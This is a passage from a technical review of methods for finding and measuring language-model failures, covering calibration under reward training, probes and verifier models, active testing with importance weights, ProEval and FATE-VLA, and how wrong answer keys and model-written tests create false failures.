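Suppose a language model can't tell apart many date questions, and the right answer is 13 for 60% of them and 14 for the other 40%. In pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives 13 a probability of 0.6 and 14 a probability of 0.4, so that its probabilities match how often each answer is right.

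Now suppose that developers train it further with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives 13 with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The assistant learns to answer 13 every time. It is now right on 60% of these questions instead of 52%, but it is wrong on the other 40% with perfect consistency. Repeated sampling would have revealed its uncertainty before this training and wouldn't afterwards. Training on majority answers, as R-Zero's Solver does, pushes a model the same way.

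Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had retrained to keep a variety of valid answers, and found these models' errors only marginally easier to predict. Ou and colleagues describe SaySelf, which trains a model to state its confidence accurately. It first uses disagreements among the model's sampled chains of reasoning to teach it to express doubt, then rewards high confidence in right answers and penalises high confidence in wrong ones. The second step uses an outside source of correct answers, which repeated sampling lacks, but testers can only use SaySelf if they can retrain the model.

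### Probes and second models

Probes can detect some self-consistent errors. They average an AUROC of 0.81 when trained and tested on the same set of questions, so the model's activations contain some information about errors that its answers don't show. The average drops to 0.75 when probes trained on trivia are tested on science, or the reverse. Testers looking for unknown failures usually have to apply a probe to a new subject in this way, because marked answers are available mainly for subjects that someone has already tested.

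Adding a second model helps more reliably. Tan and colleagues feed the target model's answer to another language model, which they call the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × target model's probe + λ × verifier's probe.

The weight λ is set to the value that works best on a separate set of answers. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a verifier with three billion parameters raised the AUROC to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. A Llama verifier with 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.879.

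With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best value of λ was 1, so the target model's own activations added nothing. The probe on the larger verifier was enough, presumably because the verifier could answer many of the questions itself. This makes the method less useful for the strongest models, which have no stronger verifier. But the verifier needs only the question and the answer, so a tester can use it without access to the target model's weights.

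The low overlap of 9.6% has a similar limitation, because it comes from comparing Qwen2.5-14B with a model five times its size. Two equally strong models trained on much the same text may share more of their errors. PAIRED has the same weakness when both of its agents fail to learn the same skill. People have also searched for confident errors by hand, as a later section describes.

A tester could still use a second model more simply, without a probe, by having it answer each question once and checking the answers on which the two models disagree. This takes one extra answer per question instead of ten, and could expose many of the errors that the target model always repeats. It would also flag the target model's correct answers whenever the second model is wrong. If the second model gets 20% of the questions wrong and the target model gets 5% wrong, up to 20% of the questions could be false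 alarms, far more than the target model's actual errors.

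## How does uncertainty decide which input to test next?

A second model often disagrees with the target model when the target is right, so a disagreement can't be counted as an error. But errors are more likely where the two disagree, so a tester can use disagreement to decide which answers to have checked. Active testing is based on this idea. The tester has a pool of unlabeled inputs, can label only some of them, and wants to estimate the target model's average loss over the whole pool. Loss measures how wrong an output is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. A surrogate model predicts the loss on every input, and the tester samples inputs with a high predicted loss more often, then weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

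### What the weights do

Suppose the pool has four inputs with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, so the true mean loss is 0.5. The tester can label only one input and has a surrogate that predicts every loss exactly. The tester draws each input with probability q, equal to its share of the total loss, and weights its loss by 1/(4q).

| Input | Loss | Probability q | Weight 1/(4q) | Weighted loss |
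|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |

Whichever input the tester draws, the weighted estimate is exactly 0.5. Without the weights, the expected value is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.31, more than two and a half times the true mean. Drawing with equal probabilities also gives 0.5 on average, but a single draw gives 0.1, 0.2 or 1.6.

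No surrogate predicts the losses perfectly. A poor one doesn't bias the weighted estimate, which is right on average as long as every input's probability is above zero, but it can make a single estimate very unreliable. Suppose the surrogate predicts losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D. D has the lowest predicted loss, so it gets a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 5. In 95% of runs the tester draws one of the other inputs and estimates about 0.1, and in the remaining 5% the tester draws D and estimates 8. These estimates average 0.5, but their standard deviation is 1.72, compared with 0.64 for equal probabilities.

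With more than one draw, the weights also have to allow for the shrinking pool, because nobody pays to label the same input twice. The usual formula for the m-th of M draws from a pool of N inputs is

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1],

where qₘ is the probability that the drawn input had at that step. The estimate is the mean of the weighted losses. For a single draw, the formula reduces to 1/(Nq), as in the table. If every remaining input is equally likely at each step, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is a plain average.

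### Building a surrogate for a language model

The surrogate estimates the probability that each answer is right, and these probabilities give an expected loss for the target model's answer. Suppose the task is to mark film reviews as positive or negative, and the loss is −ln of the probability that the target model gave to the right label. If the target model gives "positive" a probability of 98% for one review and the surrogate gives it only 40%, the expected loss is −0.4 ln 0.98 − 0.6 ln 0.02 = 2.36. For a second review, where both models give "positive" 98%, the expected loss is 0.10. The tester is therefore 24 times as likely to draw the first review as the second. This can expose confident errors that the target model's own uncertainty would miss, provided the surrogate doesn't make the same errors.

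Earlier forms of active testing retrained the surrogate as labels came in and ran both the surrogate and the target model on the whole pool, which takes too much computation for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation in three ways. They built the surrogate by putting labelled examples, usually 50, in the prompt of an existing language model, and never updated it. They used surrogates smaller than the target model. They also tried sampling by the surrogate's own uncertainty, so that the target model had to answer only the inputs drawn. This last version can't detect disagreement between the two models, because it chooses inputs before the target answers them, but it still worked well when a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was the surrogate for one with 70 billion.

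Their main experiments used these two Llama models as targets, each with and without examples in the prompt. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, telling subjective from objective sentences, and detecting hate speech. Across targets, tasks, surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling.

That figure refers to squared error. In the units of the loss itself, the error is about 18% smaller. Random sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match this result. The saving is modest but useful if experts do the labelling.

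The median also hides a large difference between targets. The next table gives the change in squared error relative to random sampling after 100 labels, for target models with examples in their prompts. It includes MMLU, which Berrada and colleagues tested separately as a harder task, and a small surrogate, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

| Target and task | Llama 7B surrogate | Llama 70B surrogate | Gemma 4B surrogate |
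|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B: financial news | −37% | −70% | −48% |
| Film reviews | −12% | −32% | −26% |
| Subjectivity | −33% | −72% | −45% |
| Hate speech | −18% | −36% | −25% |
| MMLU | −14% | −57% | −51% |
| Llama 70B: financial news | −38% | −51% | −49% |
| Film reviews | −13% | +78% | 0% |
| Subjectivity | +25% | −24% | +2% |
| Hate speech | +14% | −5% | −12% |
| MMLU | +23% | +10% | −17% |

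Active testing beat random sampling in all 15 comparisons for the smaller target, but did worse in six of the 15 for the larger one. Wrong labels in the data, discussed in a later section, caused the worst of these, the 78% increase. In several others, the surrogate was weaker than the target. When a weak model disagrees with a strong one, the weak model is usually wrong, so the disagreement is a poor guide to the strong model's errors. On the subjectivity task, the 70B surrogate's expected losses for the 7B target had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual losses, but the correlation was −0.03 when the roles were reversed.

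Gemma did better than both Llama surrogates on MMLU with the 70B target, although it is far smaller than the target. Berrada and colleagues suggest that using a surrogate from a different model family helps, presumably because it shares fewer of the target's errors. By 300 labels, however, even Gemma did no better than random sampling.

A bad surrogate usually does little harm, partly because Berrada and colleagues never let an input's probability fall below a tenth of what equal sampling would give it. This limits the weight of a single draw to about ten. Without such a floor, an input with a very low probability could dominate the estimate if it were drawn.

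### Judging the estimate from a single run

A tester runs active testing once and needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the likely error by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the weighted losses already collected and measuring how much the sample averages vary. They also compute 95% intervals for the squared error of the estimate, not for the target model's loss. These intervals contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time for most runs with at least 100 labels.

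Resampling can't account for an error that the tester never drew. Suppose 5% of the draws would produce a very large weighted loss, as with D under the bad surrogate. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, in which case the resampled averages will look reassuringly similar.

A tester can also average the surrogate's expected losses over the whole pool, instead of weighting the labelled results, and use labels only to improve the surrogate. Any error in the surrogate then carries directly into the estimate. When Berrada and colleagues tried this with fixed surrogates that took little compute, it did much worse than weighting in most cases. The method needs a surrogate that learns from the target's results.

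### Learning from other models' scores

ProEval, which Huang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, uses a surrogate of this kind. Its Gaussian process starts from a prior, which consists of a predicted score for each input and a covariance for each pair of inputs. A positive covariance means models tend to pass both inputs or fail both. ProEval calculates the prior from the results of models that others have already tested on the same questions.

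Suppose four earlier models have answered three date questions, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

| Earlier model | Leap day in 2028 | Leap day in 2032 | Interval within May |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the tester runs question t and ignores noise, the prediction for any other question x changes as follows:

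new prediction for x = old prediction for x + [k(x, t) / k(t, t)] × (result on t − old prediction for t).

Here k(x, t) is the covariance of questions x and t, and k(t, t) is the variance of t. The 2028 question has a variance of 0.33, a covariance of 0.33 with the 2032 question, and a covariance of −0.17 with the May question. When the date assistant fails the 2028 question, the prediction for 2032 rises from 0.50 to 1, and the prediction for May falls from 0.25 to 0. This one test raises the estimated failure rate over the three questions from 42% to 67%.

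The uncertainty changes too. The deviation for the 2032 question drops to zero, because no earlier model passed one leap-day question and failed the other. Four models are too few to justify that certainty. A Gaussian process used in practice includes a noise term, which makes its predictions change less.

To estimate the average score, ProEval tests the question that would most reduce the variance of the estimated average. In the example, testing either leap-day question would remove 82% of that variance, and testing the May question only 3%. These figures depend only on the covariances, not on the target model's results, so the tester can choose all the questions in advance and run them in parallel.

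### How much the earlier scores help

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval with 16 models and nine benchmarks covering maths, reasoning, law, questions about images and judgements of harmful content. In the main comparison, the budget was 1% of each benchmark, or 7 to 20 questions. The table gives the absolute error in the estimated failure rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the nine benchmarks.

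| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 6.7 |
| Earlier models' scores, random questions | 2.7 |
| Earlier models' scores, chosen questions | 1.5 |
| Text embeddings, chosen questions | 10.6 |
| Text embeddings tuned on earlier results, chosen questions | 7.3 |
| Text embeddings, no earlier results on the benchmark | 7.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the earlier scores, which cut the error by four points even when the questions are random. Choosing the questions removes another 1.2 points.

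The last three rows are for versions that estimate covariance from the wording of the questions, so that similar questions get similar predictions. A tester needs such a version for a new benchmark, since no model has answered its questions yet. Huang and colleagues point out that the version without earlier results beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but it lost badly enough on the other three to be no better on average. A stronger embedding helps. With 50 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the error was 9.0 points with the weakest of four embedding models and 4.3 with the best. The failure rate on random StrategyQA questions is about 17%, so a plain average over 50 of them would be off by about four points.

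Including the target model's written reasoning in the embedding sometimes reduced the error further (from 12.8 points to 7.1 on StrategyQA), but it raised the error on the law questions. It also requires the target model to answer every question in the pool before the tester chooses any, so it reduces the number of answers to judge but not the number the model must generate.

ProEval's main result is that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. The comparison covers Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks, and ProEval often needed only one or two questions when it had earlier scores to use. Two answers alone can't establish a failure rate, so such an estimate is mostly an average of similar models' failure rates, adjusted slightly. The sample count is also the smallest number of questions that brings the error within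 one point. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when that has happened, and the next result may push the error above one point again.

### When no earlier model is similar

Averaging the scores of similar models gives a poor estimate when the target model is unlike them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ProEval's estimate from earlier scores was off by 29.8 percentage points for the small model Gemma 3 12B, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 11.6 and 7.6 points. Choosing the wrong pair of earlier models for the prior could make the error up to 100 times as large as with the best pair.

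ProEval tries to prevent this by grouping models according to which questions they get wrong on other benchmarks and taking the prior only from the target's group. If that group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. Huang and colleagues grouped models by their results on SVAMP, a second set of maths problems, and found that Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-32B fell outside the main group. The grouping therefore gives some warning of the failures on GSM8K, but it requires results for the target on at least one other benchmark.

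Large errors also occurred for Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't listed among these outliers. Models that fail the same maths questions can still judge safety differently. On DICES, which compares models' safety judgements with people's, the estimate for Gemini 3 Flash was off by 18.4 points, compared with 6.0 for random sampling.

Huang and colleagues prove that a prior learned from data gives an unbiased estimate with a bounded error, assuming the target model's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores. An outlier model violates that assumption. The error bound is also useful only when there are more earlier models than test questions, but the experiments had 16 models and at least 700 questions.

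A prior made from earlier models' scores can miss a new failure on a question that every earlier model passed. The predicted failure score for that question is 0 and so is its variance, so no result on any other question can change the prediction. If the date assistant were the first model to fail on February 1900, ProEval would keep predicting a success there until someone tested it. Versions based on text embeddings avoid this problem because their variance doesn't depend on whether earlier models disagreed.

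### ProEval's rule for finding failures

For failure discovery, ProEval replaces the estimation rule with one that depends on the results so far. Let μ be the predicted severity of the target's error on an input, σ the deviation of that prediction, λ the score that counts as a failure and β a weight on uncertainty. An input qualifies if

μ + βσ ≥ λ,

and among the inputs that qualify, ProEval picks the one with the largest variance, σ². The table applies the rule with λ = 0.5 and β = 2.

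| Predicted severity μ | Deviation σ | μ + 2σ | Qualifies? | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.0225 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.47 | No | – |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.15 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0004 |

The input with a predicted severity of 0.30 qualifies because the surrogate's prediction is uncertain enough that a true severity of 0.5 is still plausible. The input at 0.45 has a higher predicted severity but doesn't qualify, because its prediction has so little uncertainty that a true severity of 0.5 is very unlikely. ProEval tests the input at 0.55 first.

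The input at 0.95, which is almost sure to be a failure, comes last of the three that qualify. This order suits a tester who wants to map the region where the model fails, but one who wants as many failure cases as possible would do better to rank the qualifying inputs by μ. Lowering β also makes the rule stricter, and at β = 0 it admits only inputs with at least an even chance of failing.

ProEval can apply the rule to existing questions, or use the highest-ranked questions as examples for a generator that writes new ones. Another version also assigns each new question a topic, balancing past success and exploration much as ProbeLLM's tree search does. Huang and colleagues ran each method ten times for 100 rounds, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and Gemini 3 Pro as the generator. The figures below come from the version with untuned text embeddings. Diversity runs from 0 to 1 and combines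 the spread of topics with differences in content.

| Questions | StrategyQA style: search error rate | Diversity | GSM8K style: search error rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Existing, chosen by the rule | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New, no examples | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
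| New, examples chosen by the rule | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| New, chosen examples and assigned topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Comparing random examples with chosen ones is the best test of the surrogate, because the generator's prompt was otherwise the same. Choosing the examples raised the search error rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on reasoning and from 6.3% to 27.7% on maths. The rule did even better on existing questions, but the failures it found there were less varied, and a benchmark can run out of them.

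Assigning topics was meant to stop the generator from copying its examples, but it raised diversity by only 0.03 on reasoning and lowered the search error rate by 14 points to 26.0%, below the 30.3% from a generator with no guidance. The 30.3% is odd, because the same unguided method reached only 20.5% on Gemma 3 27B, which failed far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash under every guided method. The unguided questions were also much more alike in content than the others, so a few repeated failures may have inflated the rate.

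Guidance raised error rates by a larger factor on stronger targets. For GPT-5, a version with tuned embeddings and assigned topics raised the search error rate on reasoning questions from 5.1% to 18.9%. On maths, chosen examples without assigned topics raised it from 3.2% to 20.5%. The error rate also depended on which model generated the questions. With chosen examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate on maths was 35.2% when GPT-5 wrote the questions and 18.9% when Gemma 3 27B wrote them. The generator also supplied the correct answers, and a later section considers how far to trust them.

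Text embeddings were no better than random sampling for estimation, yet they roughly quadrupled the search error rate on existing maths questions. Estimation requires predictions at the right level, because if every prediction is ten points too high, the average is too. The same error doesn't affect discovery, because it leaves the order of the questions unchanged and the surrogate only has to separate the harder ones from the easier ones.

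### Predicting where a robot will fail

Prediction is easier for a surrogate when a few numbers describe each input. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested a surrogate on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each simulated scene specified one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge, and its position and orientation. The instruction was always to pick up that object. The simulator checked whether the robot had grasped and lifted it, so the oracle didn't depend on another model's judgement.

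To spread out its first scenes, the search generates a set of random candidates and runs the one farthest from every scene tested so far. Once it has produced at least one success and one failure, it trains a classifier to predict failure and retrains it after every scene. The classifier is either a decision tree, which splits the scenes by a series of yes-or-no conditions, or a random forest, which averages 150 such trees.

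Kanwal and colleagues used the predictions in two ways. One method sorts the candidates by distance from earlier scenes and runs the first that the classifier expects to fail. The other gives each candidate the score

α × probability of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes,

with the distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α grows with the share of the budget already spent, up to a limit of 0.85. Suppose one candidate has a failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.8. At scene 20 of 200, α is 0.1 and the scores are 0.27 and 0.75, so the search runs the unfamiliar scene. At scene 170, α is 0.85, the scores are 0.80 and 0.38, and the search runs the likely failure. The preference switches halfway through the budget.

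The table gives the median search error rate over ten runs of 200 scenes each.

| Robot model | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes | Best method with a classifier | Gain over random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 23.3 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 29.7 |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 19.7 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 2.2 |

Spreading the scenes out added at most 1.5 points, so nearly all the gain comes from the learned predictions. The best method varied between models, and Kanwal and colleagues picked it after seeing the results. That selection doesn't explain the gains, because on the first three models even the worst of the four methods with a classifier beat random scenes by at least 11 points. OpenVLA-7B failed almost everywhere, so the search had little to learn.

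The abstract reports that GR00T-N1.6's success rate dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%. Only the choice of scenes changed, so this drop is a rise in the search error rate.

Methods that found more failures didn't always find them on a wider range of objects. On GR00T-N1.6, random scenes exposed failures on 95.7% of the objects. The sorting method with a random forest had the highest search error rate but exposed failures on only 84.8% of them. Scoring candidates by both probability and distance exposed failures on 97.1%, with a search error rate only 2.5 points lower.

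These results come from one simulated task with seven objects. With so few features, a small classifier can learn a lot from 200 scenes. Text is much harder to reduce to a few features. With thousands of labelled paragraphs from SEA, a language model could predict GPT-4o's failures only about two times in three.

### What each rule loses at the other's job

The same surrogate can lead to opposite choices of what to test next, depending on what the tester wants to learn. Suppose a pool contains 900 ordinary date questions and 100 leap-day questions, and assume for simplicity that testing one question reveals the score of every question in its group.

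| | Ordinary questions | Leap-day questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 900 | 100 |
| Predicted severity | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Deviation | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prediction plus two deviations | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Deviation of the overall average after a test in this group | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Before any test, the deviation of the overall average is 0.095. The estimation rule selects an ordinary question, because that group makes up most of the average, and testing it cuts the deviation to 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the failure rule selects a leap-day question, and testing it barely changes the deviation.

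A tester who uses the estimation rule to look for failures will first test a group with a predicted severity of 0.10 instead of one with 0.60. More generally, the rule assigns few tests to small groups, however badly the model does on them. It can also use up the available tests on questions the target model is likely to pass, since the tester may learn as much about the average from a pass as from a failure.

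The opposite mistake, reporting a failure search's error rate as the model's overall failure rate, is more misleading. On existing StrategyQA questions, ProEval's failure rule had a search error rate of 48.0%, compared with 17.3% for random questions, so the first figure would overstate the model's failure rate on the benchmark by about 31 points. Weights can't correct this, because the rule always picks the top-ranked input and every other input has zero probability of being chosen. The tester could average the surrogate's predictions over the pool instead, but the rule never tests inputs that the surrogate confidently predicts are safe. If the 900 ordinary questions had a true severity of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the overall estimate would stay nine points too low.

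Active testing avoids this by drawing inputs at random, favoring those with high expected losses. It finds more failures than uniform sampling but fewer than a rule that always picks the input most likely to fail. Because every input has some chance of being tested, the tester can use the same labels both to collect failures and to estimate how common they are.

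## Are the failures that these methods report real?

In active testing, the same labels serve to collect failures and to count them, so a wrong label does damage twice. Any failure search really finds inputs on which the target model and the oracle disagree, and sometimes the oracle is the one at fault. The date assistant could get the blame for a right answer in several ways:

- The writer of the answer key forgot that 2028 is a leap year. The key has 13, and the assistant correctly answers 14.
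- The question is ambiguous. The key gives four days from Monday to Friday, and the assistant counts both ends and answers five.
- The marking program rejects valid answers. It accepts only "14", and the assistant writes "two weeks".
- A judge model makes a mistake. It reads an explanation that mentions 13 before settling on 14, and marks the answer wrong.

An oracle can also accept wrong answers, which hides real failures instead of inventing false ones.

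### How a few wrong keys produce many false failures

Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions and the keys to 3% of them, or 30, are wrong. The target model answers 5% of the questions wrongly, and its errors are independent of the errors in the keys. It makes 50 real errors. It also answers 95% of the 30 badly keyed questions correctly, and the oracle marks those 28.5 answers wrong. Of the 78.5 apparent failures, 36% are therefore false. (This assumes that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key.)

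If k is the share of wrong keys and e is the target model's true error rate, then

false share of apparent failures = k(1 − e) / [k(1 − e) + e].

The table applies this formula with k = 3%.

| True error rate | Real errors per 1,000 | False failures per 1,000 | False share | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 24.0 | 11% | 22.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 28.5 | 36% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 29.7 | 75% | 4.0% |
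| 0.1% | 1 | 30.0 | 97% | 3.1% |

As a model improves, its real failures become rarer, but the number of false ones barely changes. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that cut its true error rate from 5% to 1% would appear only to have halved it, from about 8% to 4%. On GPQA Diamond, where the best model was marked wrong on about nine of 198 questions, the same rate of wrong keys would account for about six of the nine. The 3% rate is hypothetical, but it shows how accurate the keys have to be before anyone can learn much from a strong model's last few errors.

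A high score also limits how many keys can be wrong. If a model matches the key on 99% of the questions, at most about 1% of the keys are wrong, unless the model shares the key writer's mistakes.

### Why searching raises the false share

The table assumes that the tester runs every question. A search instead moves towards inputs that the target model seems to fail, and a correct answer looks like a failure when the key is wrong. Suppose all 30 wrong keys belong to 100 leap-day questions, which the key writer found hard, and the model errs on 5% of questions of every kind. Its apparent error rate is 33.5% on the leap-day questions and 5% on the other 900. The search will soon concentrate on leap days, where 85% of the apparent failures are false.

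Wrong answer keys probably cluster in this way, because questions that are hard for the target model are often hard for whoever writes the key. The majority answers that R-Zero used as keys became less reliable as its questions got harder.

Repeating a question helps separate consistent failures from occasional ones, but it also selects for questions with wrong keys. Suppose the model's 5% error rate comes from 100 questions that it gets wrong half the time, and the tester keeps only questions that it fails five times in a row. About three questions with correct keys remain. All 30 with wrong keys also remain, because no answer the model gives will match the key. About 90% of the resulting list therefore consists of errors in the key. Any errors that the model always repeats would also remain and lower that share.

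### Wrong labels in human-made test sets

People make these mistakes too. Berrada and colleagues got their worst result, the 78% increase in squared error, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that human annotators labeled positive or negative. In that test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was both the surrogate and the target.

To find out why, Berrada and colleagues looked at the sentences in their pool of 10,000 on which the target model had the highest loss. For 45 sentences, the loss was above 5, meaning the model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%. They judged 75% of these to be mislabelled. Of the 136 sentences with a loss above 3 (a probability below 5%), they judged 67% to be mislabelled. These roughly 91 wrong labels made up less than 1% of the pool.

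The weights used in active testing explain how so few wrong labels could do so much harm. Suppose a clearly positive sentence is labelled "negative", and the surrogate and the target both give "positive" a probability of 99%. The surrogate predicts a loss of 0.06, so the tester rarely draws the sentence, but the target's actual loss is 4.6. When the tester does draw it, it multiplies this large loss by a large weight. A less confident surrogate that gives "positive" a probability of only 80% predicts a loss of 0.93, so the tester draws the sentence more often and gives it a smaller weight. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well on the same target.

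Removing the 45 sentences reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it. This doesn't quite prove that the bad labels caused it, because removing the highest losses would make almost any estimate more stable. The 136 also included about 45 correctly labelled sentences on which the model was confidently wrong, and a failure search is meant to find such errors. A tester who deletes every high-loss input would delete these along with the mislabelled sentences.

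Labels can also be too narrow. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) compared the answers of three models, including GPT-4, with the labels in four human-labelled datasets. The answers differed from the labels in 18% of tests on sentiment, 24% on question answering, 29% on whether one sentence follows from another, and 87% on Re-DocRED, which asks how two people or things in a text are related.

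The models are probably not that bad at the task. Re-DocRED provides several possible relations for each input, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the expected answer. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that answers "singer" when the label is "author" counts as wrong. A search run on this dataset would find "failures" almost everywhere.

### Faults in tests that models write

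When a language model writes the test, its mistakes go into the oracle. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with tests of computer code. They asked coding agents to write tests, instead of solutions, for 300 programming tasks. Each task came with ten hidden programs: the reference solution, four valid alternatives and five faulty programs. A good set of tests should accept all five valid programs and reject all five faulty ones, as well as the unfinished starting program.

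The usual check of a test set uses only the starting program and the reference solution. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, wrote test sets that passed this check on 59.67% of tasks but judged every program correctly on only 28.00%. More than half of the test sets that passed the check therefore misjudged at least one other program. On average, the agent's tests rejected 27% of the valid alternatives and accepted 21% of the faulty programs.

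At those rates, if a target model wrote 1,000 programs and 50 were faulty, the tests would flag about 40 of the faulty programs and 260 of the valid ones, so 87% of the reported failures would be false. The share would probably be lower in practice, because Li and colleagues chose valid alternatives that differ from one another, which makes them harder to recognise as valid, and because the averages include tests that a tester would discard for rejecting even the reference solution.

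Two experts classified 286 failed attempts by agents from six model families. They attributed 143 to faulty checks, 99 to missing cases and 44 to errors in running the tests. The sample contained only failures, so this doesn't mean that half of all generated tests are faulty. Some of the faulty checks were too weak, and such checks would hide a target model's failures. For example, one set of tests for a program that separates groups of brackets checked only the number of groups returned, so it accepted a program that discarded valid groups.

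Rewriting existing questions is safer than inventing new ones because the original answer is known, but rewriting can change the problem. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model alter 100 school maths problems, for example by rewording them, adding typing errors or adding irrelevant facts. Automatic checks tested whether each altered problem kept the original numbers and, for most kinds of change, the original meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, the checks rejected 1,200 (21%) and admitted 4,473.

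The checks rely partly on language models, and Golsefid notes that they still need validating against human judgement. They may have rejected some sound candidates and admitted some faulty ones. If all 1,200 rejections were right and the checks caught 90% of the faulty candidates, they admitted another 133, or 3% of the admitted tests. The share must be lower for some kinds of change. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the expected answer on about 99% of the tests with extra padding, with larger changes weighted more heavily, and it could hardly have done so if 3% of the expected answers were wrong.

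Other results in the same study depend on what counts as a failure. One group of tests used versions of the problems with an impossible premise, which the model was supposed to point out (for the date assistant, this could be a question about 30 February). Three of the four models did so only 7% to 8% of the time, but their instructions told them to return a final number, so readers may disagree about whether giving one was a failure. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models under test, also scored these responses.

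### Answers taken from documents

A generator can take its answers from a document instead of relying on its own knowledge. The clearest example is SEA, which writes questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. Song and colleagues had five college students compare 1,000 randomly chosen questions and answers with their source paragraphs, and all 1,000 passed. By the rule of three, the share of answers that the paragraph doesn't support is probably below 0.3%. The true limit is somewhat higher, because questions come in groups of 25 from the same paragraph and some reword others.

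This is good evidence that GPT-4o copies facts accurately from a paragraph in front of it, a fairly easy task. But the paragraph itself may be wrong or out of date, and a target model that gives the correct answer would then be marked wrong. The target also never sees the paragraph. A question such as "In which year did the exhibition open?" is clear to a student reading about a single exhibition, but the target has to guess which exhibition is meant. Questions like this could partly explain Song and colleagues' finding that models struggle with dates and places of minor exhibitions. Their check couldn't rule this out, because it gave the students the same information as the generator.

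The students also checked a sample of all the questions, not just those the models got wrong. This hardly matters for unsupported answers, because only 0.3% of the questions had them, while the models' average error rate was 38%. It matters more for vague questions, which models are especially likely to get wrong.

### Running programs and comparing attempts

For arithmetic or dates, ProbeLLM's generator can run a program to compute the answer. This prevents calculation errors, but the program can still compute the wrong thing. For example, if the generator takes "from Monday to Friday" to exclude one end, its program will return four every time. The faulty code tests in TestPrism were also programs, and they gave the wrong verdict for the same kind of reason.

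In the main ProbeLLM experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and answer keys, then judged the answers. The judge compares each answer with the key, which is easier than judging it from scratch. But if GPT-5.2 misreads a question when it writes the key, the judge has no second source to check the key against.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 4% of answers, the majority is wrong on only about 0.5%. But models trained on similar text share some of their errors, and a vote can't correct those.

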